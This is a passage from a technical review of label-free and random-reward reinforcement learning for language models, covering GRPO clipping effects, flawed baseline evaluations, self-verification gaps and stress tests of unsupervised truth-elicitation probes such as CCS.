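The token then contributes $\min\{\rho_t\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\}$ to the objective, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. With that value, this term stops raising the token's probability once $\rho_t$ passes 1.2 if the advantage $\hat A$ is positive, and stops lowering it once $\rho_t$ falls below 0.8 if the advantage is negative.

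In slides about their paper, Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping never limits increases, though it limits decreases at 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024.

Most of Qwen2.5-Math's answers contain code, but that alone does not explain why random rewards favour code. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the average advantage is zero and it penalises a common kind of answer as often as it rewards it. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes should cancel out over time. Clipping upsets this balance because it stops only the downward pushes on a very likely token. Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, a mechanism their June 2025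 abstract had left to future work.

Without clipping, the runs became more erratic and showed little or no improvement on average. In a 2025 note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm without clipping, behaved as expected.

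Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the two limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The researchers measured both effects by making one update to Qwen2.5-3B, copying the result, and giving each copy the same second update with different limits switched on. The upper limit lowered entropy two to three times as much as the lower limit raised it, so random rewards made the model more certain when both limits were set to 0.2.

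This bias depends on pretraining, because it requires very uneven token probabilities. Before RL, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave the most likely token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions in its answers to GSM8K questions. In a model with random weights, whose token probabilities are nearly equal, entropy stayed roughly constant.

However, the bias doesn't depend on the model family. Park and colleagues found that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Clipping may explain why random rewards change a model, but it can't explain why Qwen improves more than the others. That difference would require Qwen's likely outputs to be better than the other models', for one of the reasons in the earlier explanations.

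### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping has too little effect to explain the gains. They split the training signal for an answer into the unclipped part and the correction that the upper limit makes to it. With Shao and colleagues' training settings, they calculate that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|\sum_t \rho_t \hat A\big|}{\mathbb{E}\,\big|\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\hat A\big|}\gtrsim 17.$$

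The unclipped signal is thus at least about 17 times as large as the correction. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

But the bound compares only sizes, not directions. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal pushes a behaviour up about as often as down, so its total effect over $n$ updates grows only like $\sqrt n$. The total effect of a correction that always pushes the same way grows like $n$. If the whole correction were that consistent and 1/17 as large as the signal in each update, its total effect would catch up after about $17^2 = 289$ updates. The real correction may be smaller or less consistent, but the bound can't rule out a gradual effect.

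Chen and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They then ran six trials with the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and six with it at 0.15. Some trials failed to improve, but the successful ones ended at roughly 70% accuracy at either limit. If these results hold up, clipping isn't necessary for the gains.

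This conflicts with Shao and colleagues' finding that removing clipping left little or no average gain. Chen and colleagues matched the other settings but told the model to put its final answer in a box, an instruction Shao and colleagues left out. The instruction could matter a great deal because Qwen2.5-Math is so sensitive to prompts. Both groups also saw large differences between runs, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

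The experiments also count against the idea that random rewards help by lowering the entropy of a model's outputs. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy could improve in both cases. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, clipping still lowered entropy, but accuracy fluctuated with little improvement over 20 passes through the data.

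### Chen and colleagues' own explanation

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose that $n_c$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct. With correct rewards, those answers would together receive a total advantage of $n_c(1-n_c/G)$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The damage $\Delta$ is the amount by which random rewards fall short of this total. If each answer has an even chance of a reward, then

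$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

With 16 samples, the expected damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues also prove that when more than half the answers are correct, rewarded mistakes cause less of the damage than unrewarded correct answers do. This fits their observation that accuracy fluctuates less during training when it starts near 70% than when it starts near 50%.

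The formula is symmetric, though, so a weak model with 2 correct answers out of 16 also has an expected damage of 1.75. The expected damage also equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards give correct answers no advantage. Expected damage can therefore explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but not why the model improves. The number of correct samples also can't be the whole explanation, since Mao and colleagues' two OLMo 2 checkpoints responded differently to identical answers and rewards.

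The main evidence from outside Qwen is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before very large updates ruined it around step 150. With clipping, the model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, so being a Qwen model is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving with random rewards.

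These results are weak evidence about Llama base models, because the distilled model had already learned from a much stronger teacher independent of Qwen. Its long solutions may also have reached the 8,192-token limit, in which case it could improve by learning to finish sooner. Chen and colleagues' second example, QwQ-32B, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so it doesn't count as a separate family here. The results also leave the question of contamination open. Chen and colleagues describe Llama as uncontaminated in one place, but elsewhere state that both the distilled model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

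### How a low starting score creates a gain

If a scoring program looks for the final answer only inside a box, it marks a correct answer outside the box as wrong. Suppose an untrained model solves 65% of problems but boxes only 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong. It would score 45.5%. Training it to box every answer would raise its score to 65% without improving its mathematics. An instruct model that solves 40% of problems and already boxes 95% of its answers could gain only 2 points this way.

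Many kinds of reward can teach a model to write answers in a format the program can read. Rewards based on correct labels or majority votes give no credit to an answer the program can't read, and a format reward trains the format directly. Even random rewards may help if they reinforce the model's most common format and that format is the right one.

The scoring program can also affect scores substantially. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers can change scores on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 was drawn, by up to 10 points. In another study they survey, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers equivalent to the reference answer.

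The table shows how much MATH-500 scores for the same untrained models vary between studies, in per cent.

| Study | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues, chat format | 40.0 | 50.6 | 38.8 |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues, plain text | 67.6 | 72.2 | – |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | 40.8 | – | 32.5 |
| Shao and colleagues | 41.6 | 49.4 | 36.8 |
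| Vakada and colleagues | 45.9 | – | – |
| Roy and colleagues | 58.2 | – | – |
| Zuo and colleagues | 60.5 | 46.7 | 48.6 |

The scores for Qwen2.5-7B differ by up to 27.6 points, more than most of the gains that these papers report for it. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a starting score of only 4.8% for the model. Llama's scores vary less, by up to 16.1 points.

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) checks seven popular papers for this problem, including *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on RL from one example, and three on confidence rewards. In most of them, the starting scores were far below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardised evaluations such as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly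 evaluated. Chandak and colleagues argue that researchers could get the same improvement without training, by using the right format, a better answer parser, the recommended sampling temperature and a few worked examples in the prompt.

In the table, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 72.2% on plain-text questions. After training in Spurious Rewards, it scores 70.8% with random rewards, 1.4 points lower, and 78.5% with correct labels, only 6.3 points higher. The comparison is rough because the untrained and trained scores come from two groups that used different evaluation settings. But Spurious Rewards also reports that a placeholder prompt helped the untrained model almost as much as random rewards did.

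These studies need other controls besides a better prompt. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that papers sometimes evaluate the trained model with a larger budget than the untrained one. Training can also turn refusals to answer into confident guesses, some of which will be right.

### Chance differences between runs

Small test sets add more uncertainty. The AIME test set has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. With one answer per question, the standard error is about 6.5 points for a model with a true accuracy of 15%. On MATH-500, it is about 2 points for a model with 70% accuracy. Averaging many answers to each AIME question reduces the error, but the result still depends on just 30 questions.

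Testing on more questions doesn't remove the differences between training runs. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct rewards three times under each of several clipping settings, averaging scores over 32 answers per question. With the usual clipping limits, the model averaged 75.6% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs. Without the upper limit, it averaged 71.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points. With that much variation, two runs with identical settings could easily differ by more than 10 points, so a few runs are not enough to tell whether clipping helps.

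Random rewards can be even less predictable. When Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo 2 checkpoint on synthetic arithmetic with random rewards, four of the eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. These four runs accounted for the average gain of 26.8 points. A researcher who trained that checkpoint only once could have concluded either that random rewards work very well or that they do nothing.

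### How much of the Qwen–Llama gap remains

Low starting scores could account for all of Qwen's lead in some MATH-500 comparisons. In Zuo and colleagues' TTRL runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 15.1. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain is measured from 72.2% instead of 46.7%, it shrinks to 11.2 points, less than Llama's. Qwen2.5-7B's gain falls from 20.0 to 12.9 points when measured from 67.6%, also below Llama's. The published gains are therefore poor evidence that Qwen learns more, though the adjusted figures don't show that Llama does, since a better prompt might raise Llama's starting score too.

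A fairer starting score doesn't explain where Qwen's ability came from, and some of the 72.2% may reflect memorised answers. The effect of a prompt also depends partly on the model. No prompt can bring out an ability that a model lacks, and the Python opening that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the Llama models perform worse.

Other differences between the families have little to do with starting scores. EMPO never converged on Llama 3 base models, and the Llama base model in He and colleagues' runs collapsed much sooner than Qwen. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers reversed the correct rewards for some training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when none were, whereas Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

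Settings that suit Qwen better may have contributed to some of these failures, but they can't easily explain the results on Countdown, where Gandhi and colleagues brought Llama up to Qwen's level by changing the text it was trained on before RL. At least that gap, then, came from the model.

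## Whether the trend supports predictions about stronger models

If some of the difference between base models is real, label-free elicitation may work better as base models improve. Wen and colleagues expect it to, because a stronger model should represent more concepts, and represent them more clearly, so there is more to elicit. Human supervision doesn't improve as models do, so a model's own labels should eventually become better than people's.

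The ICM results partly support the prediction that label-free elicitation works better on stronger models. ICM came closer to matching training with labels on the larger Llama model, but not on the stronger Claude model. However, comparing two models at a time can't establish a trend. A forecast needs a measure that rises steadily across many models.

### Self-checking and pretraining compute

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed such a measure and computed it on GSM8K for 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi series (Yi is from the Chinese company 01.AI). They studied whether a model can improve by checking its own answers, which could work if it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and kept only those it judged to be good.

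The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. It estimates how much one round of training on the kept answers could improve the model. The relative gap divides this improvement, question by question, by the room that was left for it:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{a_{\text{kept}}(x)-a(x)}{1-a(x)}\right],$$

where $a(x)$ is the accuracy of all the answers to question $x$ and $a_{\text{kept}}(x)$ is the accuracy of those kept. If checking raises one model's accuracy on a question from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 92%, the gaps are 10 points and 2 points, but the relative gap is 20% for both.

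The trend was clearest when the models wrote a short justification, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and kept those scoring at least 8. With this method, the relative gap rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining), and Song and colleagues conjecture that the relation is linear. The table gives their GSM8K results for the Qwen1.5 family.

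| Size | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The 7B model falls below the 4B one, so the rise isn't strictly monotonic, although Song and colleagues describe it that way. More importantly, the gap in points hardly changes from 4B to 72B, while the relative gap doubles, mainly because the share of wrong answers halves from about 50% to 25%.

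The trend is still real, because a better model's mistakes are harder to catch. When Song and colleagues used one model to check another's answers, a fixed checker produced smaller gains as the model writing the answers became more capable. Larger Qwen1.5 models must therefore be better checkers to gain the same two points. But their checking seems to have improved only as fast as their answering.

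The relative gap compares the improvement with a perfect score, not with the score after training on correct labels, so it can't show whether self-checking comes closer to labelled training as models grow.

### Where the trend fails

The result depends on how the model checks its answers. Song and colleagues also had the models label answers as "Correct" or "Incorrect" without any justification, and kept the 20% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct". With this method, the relative gap was −15.5% for the 14B Qwen1.5 model and 18.7% for the 72B model. Even with written justifications, raising the required score from 8 to 9 changed the 7B model's relative gap from 5.5% to −0.4%. The chat versions of Qwen1.5 did not show the trend, but the Llama 2 chat models did.

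Larger models did not improve for more rounds than smaller ones. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models from 7B to 72B on the answers each model had kept, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. For the 7B model, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model was losing rare correct answers. This loss did not occur when Song and colleagues used correct labels to filter the answers, but it did when they used the 72B model to check the 7B model's answers. The much stronger checker evidently still approved some wrong answers, and training then concentrated on them.

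By contrast, self-checking helped only some of the largest models on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2 72B by 17 points, from 8.8%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B by 5.5 points, from 1.7%. It slightly lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku.

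Because the improvement was sudden, anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted no gain for Qwen2 72B. A method's failure on small models is therefore weak evidence that it will fail on large ones. But size did not guarantee success, since one model gained 17 points while another of nearly the same size gained nothing.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap showed no trend with model size. It stayed below one point at every size of Qwen2, even though accuracy rose from 6.5% at 0.5B to 41.5% at 72B. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, and that checking adds little. However, they tested this only with "Correct" or "Incorrect" labels, the kind of checking that had proved unreliable in mathematics.

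### Facts that models can check but not recall

Later work contradicts that explanation of the factual results. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. They used two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, from 3B to 14B. All the models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could recall it. With more training, the gap between recognition and recall usually closed, and it closed sooner in the larger models. Training on unrelated facts afterwards reopened it, because the models lost the ability to recall facts sooner than the ability to recognise them.

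A factual gap may thus be a stage in learning rather than a fixed property of factual questions. The models in Song and colleagues' test may have learned most of the answers either well or not at all. A stronger model therefore won't necessarily have more facts left to elicit. It will have fully learned some facts that a weaker model could only recognise, and it will have begun to recognise others. The amount left to elicit depends on how many facts are in each group.

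Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in flagship models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families. They asked about S&P 500 share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, topics that differ widely in how much people write about them. For older events, the models often could not recall the answer, though they could sometimes recognise it. For recent events, they could usually do both, except with lottery numbers, which they never fully learned. These 2026 models can recognise some facts that they fail to produce. The experiment did not train them on their own judgements, so it does not show whether label-free training would recover those facts.

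Self-checking can also preserve outdated beliefs. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. A rule against contradictions, like ICM's, would force a choice between them but wouldn't show which one to choose.

### What 29 reasoning traces can elicit

An experiment with supervision gives more direct evidence that large models have more to elicit. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1. The 32B model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5B and 7B models gained little or got worse, even though they improved at predicting such solutions.

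So few examples can hardly teach much mathematics, which suggests that the 32B model already had the ability. Larger models might instead learn more from each example because they have more parameters to adjust. To test this, the researchers restricted training to a rank-1 LoRA, a very small set of added parameters, 0.03% as many as they had trained before. The 32B models still improved substantially, so a greater capacity to learn new material is unlikely to explain the difference.

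The result is only partly relevant to label-free methods, because R1 is a much stronger model whose solutions show the trained model what good reasoning looks like. A model that rewards its own answers gets no such examples. Vakada and colleagues greatly improved a 7B Qwen2.5 base model with majority votes and very few added parameters, so the failure at 7B doesn't show that smaller models have nothing to elicit. The size at which elicitation starts to work may depend on the number of examples, the kind of reasoning they show and how much ability earlier tuning has already elicited.

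### Tasks without known answers

The first argument against extrapolating is that the evidence covers a narrow range. Most label-free RL results come from models with 0.5B to 8B parameters on school and competition mathematics. A few go up to 32B, but moving from there to a frontier model changes the size, training data and tasks all at once. Even a modest change can matter. Shrivastava and colleagues showed that label-free fine-tuning no longer matched fine-tuning with correct labels when the training set grew to about 30,000 examples.

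Mathematics benchmarks also have answer keys, whereas label-free methods would be most useful for questions that people can't answer. Researchers who study easy-to-hard generalization face the same problem when they train a model on correctly labelled easy tasks in the hope that it will do well on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy data recovered 70–100% of the gain from training on hard data, at every model size tested. But the researchers could only use hard questions that people had labelled reliably, and they couldn't rule out that the models had memorised some of the answers. They also found signs that training on easy data recovers less of the gain when the test questions are much harder than the training questions.

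*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested a larger jump in difficulty with chess puzzles. Models trained on puzzles rated 900 or below did no better than untrained models on puzzles rated above 2,000, and sometimes did slightly worse. The ratings measure difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for a model. Still, the result suggests that training can improve performance on easy problems without improving it on hard ones.

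A different objection is that some consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong, so Shrivastava and colleagues see "no strong reason" to expect their simple techniques to draw superhuman knowledge out of very powerful base models. Base models learn from human writing. If nearly everyone who writes about a question makes the same mistake, the mistaken answers will be consistent with each other and easy for a model to predict. A search for coherent labels could then select those answers. A stronger model may have more accurate knowledge, but it will also be better at predicting what people wrongly believe.

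ICM's high score on TruthfulQA is some evidence against this worry, since the method mostly avoided common misconceptions. However, people have corrected those misconceptions in writing, so the pretraining text probably contains the right answers too. A leak in the consistency rule may also have raised the score. On a question that people have never answered correctly, the model would have to work out the right answer itself, and the method would have to select that answer over the familiar wrong one.

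### Probes that find a feature other than truth

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research showed how a prominent belief can displace the truth. The proof in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS doesn't optimise for knowledge is short. Take any yes–no property of a question, $h(q_i)$, such as whether the text ends in a certain word, and let the probe give $p(x_i^+)=h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-)=1-h(q_i)$. The loss for that pair is then

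$$\big[h(q_i)-(1-(1-h(q_i)))\big]^2+\min\{h(q_i),1-h(q_i)\}^2=0,$$

which is the lowest possible value. The second term vanishes because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1. The proof shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that CCS will find it or that a linear probe can represent it.

The researchers added features to a set of film reviews and trained probes to classify the reviews as positive or negative. They used T5 models with 11 billion parameters and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the accuracy of Chinchilla's probes on the reviews fell to chance. Many CCS probes instead separated the two words perfectly, though others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

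A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's real sentiment poorly. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which encouraged this result. In a third version, Alice gave no opinion on the test question, but earlier examples showed her always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes misclassified texts about companies, as Alice would have. A simpler probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which Burns and colleagues had also tried, still classified these texts accurately.

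The last version is the most relevant to stronger models because the probe had to pick up a point of view rather than a repeated word. The researchers say they don't know whether any of the probes track Alice's beliefs. In the version with stated opinions, for example, a probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

From these results, the DeepMind researchers argue that the problem will persist as models improve. To predict text on the internet, a model must represent what political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own, so adding further consistency tests won't single out the truth. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge, but the DeepMind researchers expect there to be many.

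Neither side has counted these features in a strong model. The argument does show that clearer representations of truth aren't enough, because a stronger model may also represent other people's beliefs more clearly. What an unsupervised probe finds depends on which representation is more prominent.

### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods under conditions that standard benchmarks leave out. They describe the tests in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the paper *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 base models. The methods included CCS, PCA probes and "bootstrapped" prompting, which reuses the model's own predictions as examples, as Shrivastava and colleagues had done. They also tried a probe trained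 with labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. As possible remedies, they tried combining that probe with CCS and combining up to 256 probes by a weighted vote.

The first test added features more prominent than truth. The 8B model had to choose the better of two solutions to a GSM8K problem after reading that a professor agreed with one of them, picked at random. Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

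Most methods also picked up a prominent feature in place of the one the prompt asked for. Canavan and colleagues asked the model whether political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true. For every method except the combined PCA probes, the predictions matched whether a statement was left-wing better than whether it was true. They also asked which comments from a news site were sexually explicit, and most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on this task, and the combined PCA probes failed.

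In the second test, all or nearly all the training examples had the same label, as they would if a developer were looking for rare cases of misconduct. The model had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The full paper measures this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75 with either the 8B or the 70B model. The probe trained only on number comparisons reached 0.67 with the 8B model and 0.87 with the 70B model.

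That is the only comparison of sizes in these tests, and it partly supports the optimists, since the larger model did much better. But the method that benefited was trained with labels, though only on an easy task. The unsupervised probes' scores may be too high, because Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true". A probe could also partly separate harmless sequences of commands from malicious ones by which model wrote them, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

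The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions middling scores. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in the 70B model's scores that came from within the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% if all the opinions get a middling score. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal opinions as correct, and CCS partly learned to separate mathematics from politics.

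No method did well on all three tests, and the method that did best changed from one dataset to the next. The tests did not include fine-tuning on self-generated labels or label-free RL, so they don't show that those methods would fail in the same way. They also don't show whether the problems shrink as models grow, because most of the tests used only one model size. They do show that a high score on GSM8K is weak evidence of how a method will perform when truth is not the most prominent feature.

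A developer might also not notice the failure. Canavan and colleagues point out that in a real application without labels, a method that has found the wrong feature may appear to work until it causes serious harm. They recommend testing new methods on datasets built to contain the expected difficulties, though real tasks may have others.

### Fixed or rising difficulty

Whether label-free methods improve with scale depends partly on whether the tasks stay the same. On a fixed benchmark, a stronger model gets more answers right, so its votes and self-checks start out better. This advantage may disappear if researchers give the stronger model harder problems.

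Song and colleagues' results allow a rough test because five of their base models had similar accuracy on GSM8K, which means the benchmark was about equally hard for them.

| Base model | Accuracy (%) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 50.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7 | 6.2 |

The largest model gained the most from checking its answers, but the smallest came second, ahead of models several times its size. When difficulty is matched, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of this gain, but five models from four generations are too few to show that size has no effect of its own.

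Which comparison matters depends on how people use the methods. Human ability stays roughly fixed, so a task slightly beyond people, such as finding a subtle error in a long proof, may become easy for a much stronger model. A trend on fixed tasks would then be the right guide, and Wen and colleagues' optimism would be reasonable. But if developers use label-free training to push each new model to the limit of its own ability, the problems will get harder as the models improve. Most of a model's votes would then be wrong, as they were when Roy and colleagues' smallest model collapsed.

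Wrong votes may also harm a stronger model more. In He and colleagues' runs, larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones on the same problems.

### Confidence on the hardest tasks

Sharpening helps only where a model's preferred answer is usually right. Predicting whether it will help on hard tasks therefore requires evidence that confidence still indicates correctness on the questions that are hardest for the model. Average accuracy can't provide this evidence, because good results on easy questions can obscure poor results on hard ones.

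Even on tasks that people can grade, a model's confidence predicts its accuracy better on some tasks than on others. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the quarter of predictions a model was most confident in were much more accurate than its average prediction on TruthfulQA, but only slightly more accurate on GSM8K and Alpaca. The TruthfulQA and Alpaca results come from the same 70B model, so the difference between them must come from the task.

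Models also tend to rate their own answers highly. When Song and colleagues asked base models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model they examined. They also had Qwen1.5 models judge the same answer 64 times, and the larger models nearly always repeated their first verdict. Asking these models again therefore adds little information, and if the first verdict is wrong, repetition makes the mistake look more certain.

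None of this shows that confidence becomes less accurate as models grow. Voting helped the larger of two Qwen2.5-Math models more than the smaller one, which suggests the opposite, but the benchmark may have leaked. A convincing test would use new problems, sort them by how often each model solves them, and check whether the most common wrong answers to the hardest problems make up a larger or smaller share of responses as models grow. In Canavan and colleagues' work, the 70B model was about as confident on political opinions, where no answer was correct, as it was in mathematics.

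### Size or training data

The trend may depend more on models' training data than on their size. Gandhi and colleagues brought a 3B Llama model up to Qwen's level on Countdown by training it on a small amount of text that showed useful reasoning habits. Song and colleagues also explain the sudoku results in terms of training data, and in Davidson and colleagues' experiments the gap between recognising and recalling a fact appeared and disappeared with exposure to it.

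If data is the main cause, larger models won't become easier to elicit unless developers keep adding the right material. Developers can add worked solutions for mathematics, because people and other models can write them, but not for tasks that nobody can do. General habits such as checking an intermediate result might still carry over to those tasks, but the experiments that isolated these habits used only a simple arithmetic game.

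If size is the main cause, the prospects for very large models are better, but forecasting would still require knowing how quickly elicitation improves with size. Song and colleagues don't expect the same slope for every family, and their figures differ widely. The relative gap on GSM8K rose by 11.8 percentage points between the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, but by only 0.6 between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2, perhaps because both Qwen2 models already solved over three-quarters of the problems. Extrapolating from Llama 2 would have greatly overestimated the effect of scaling up Qwen2.
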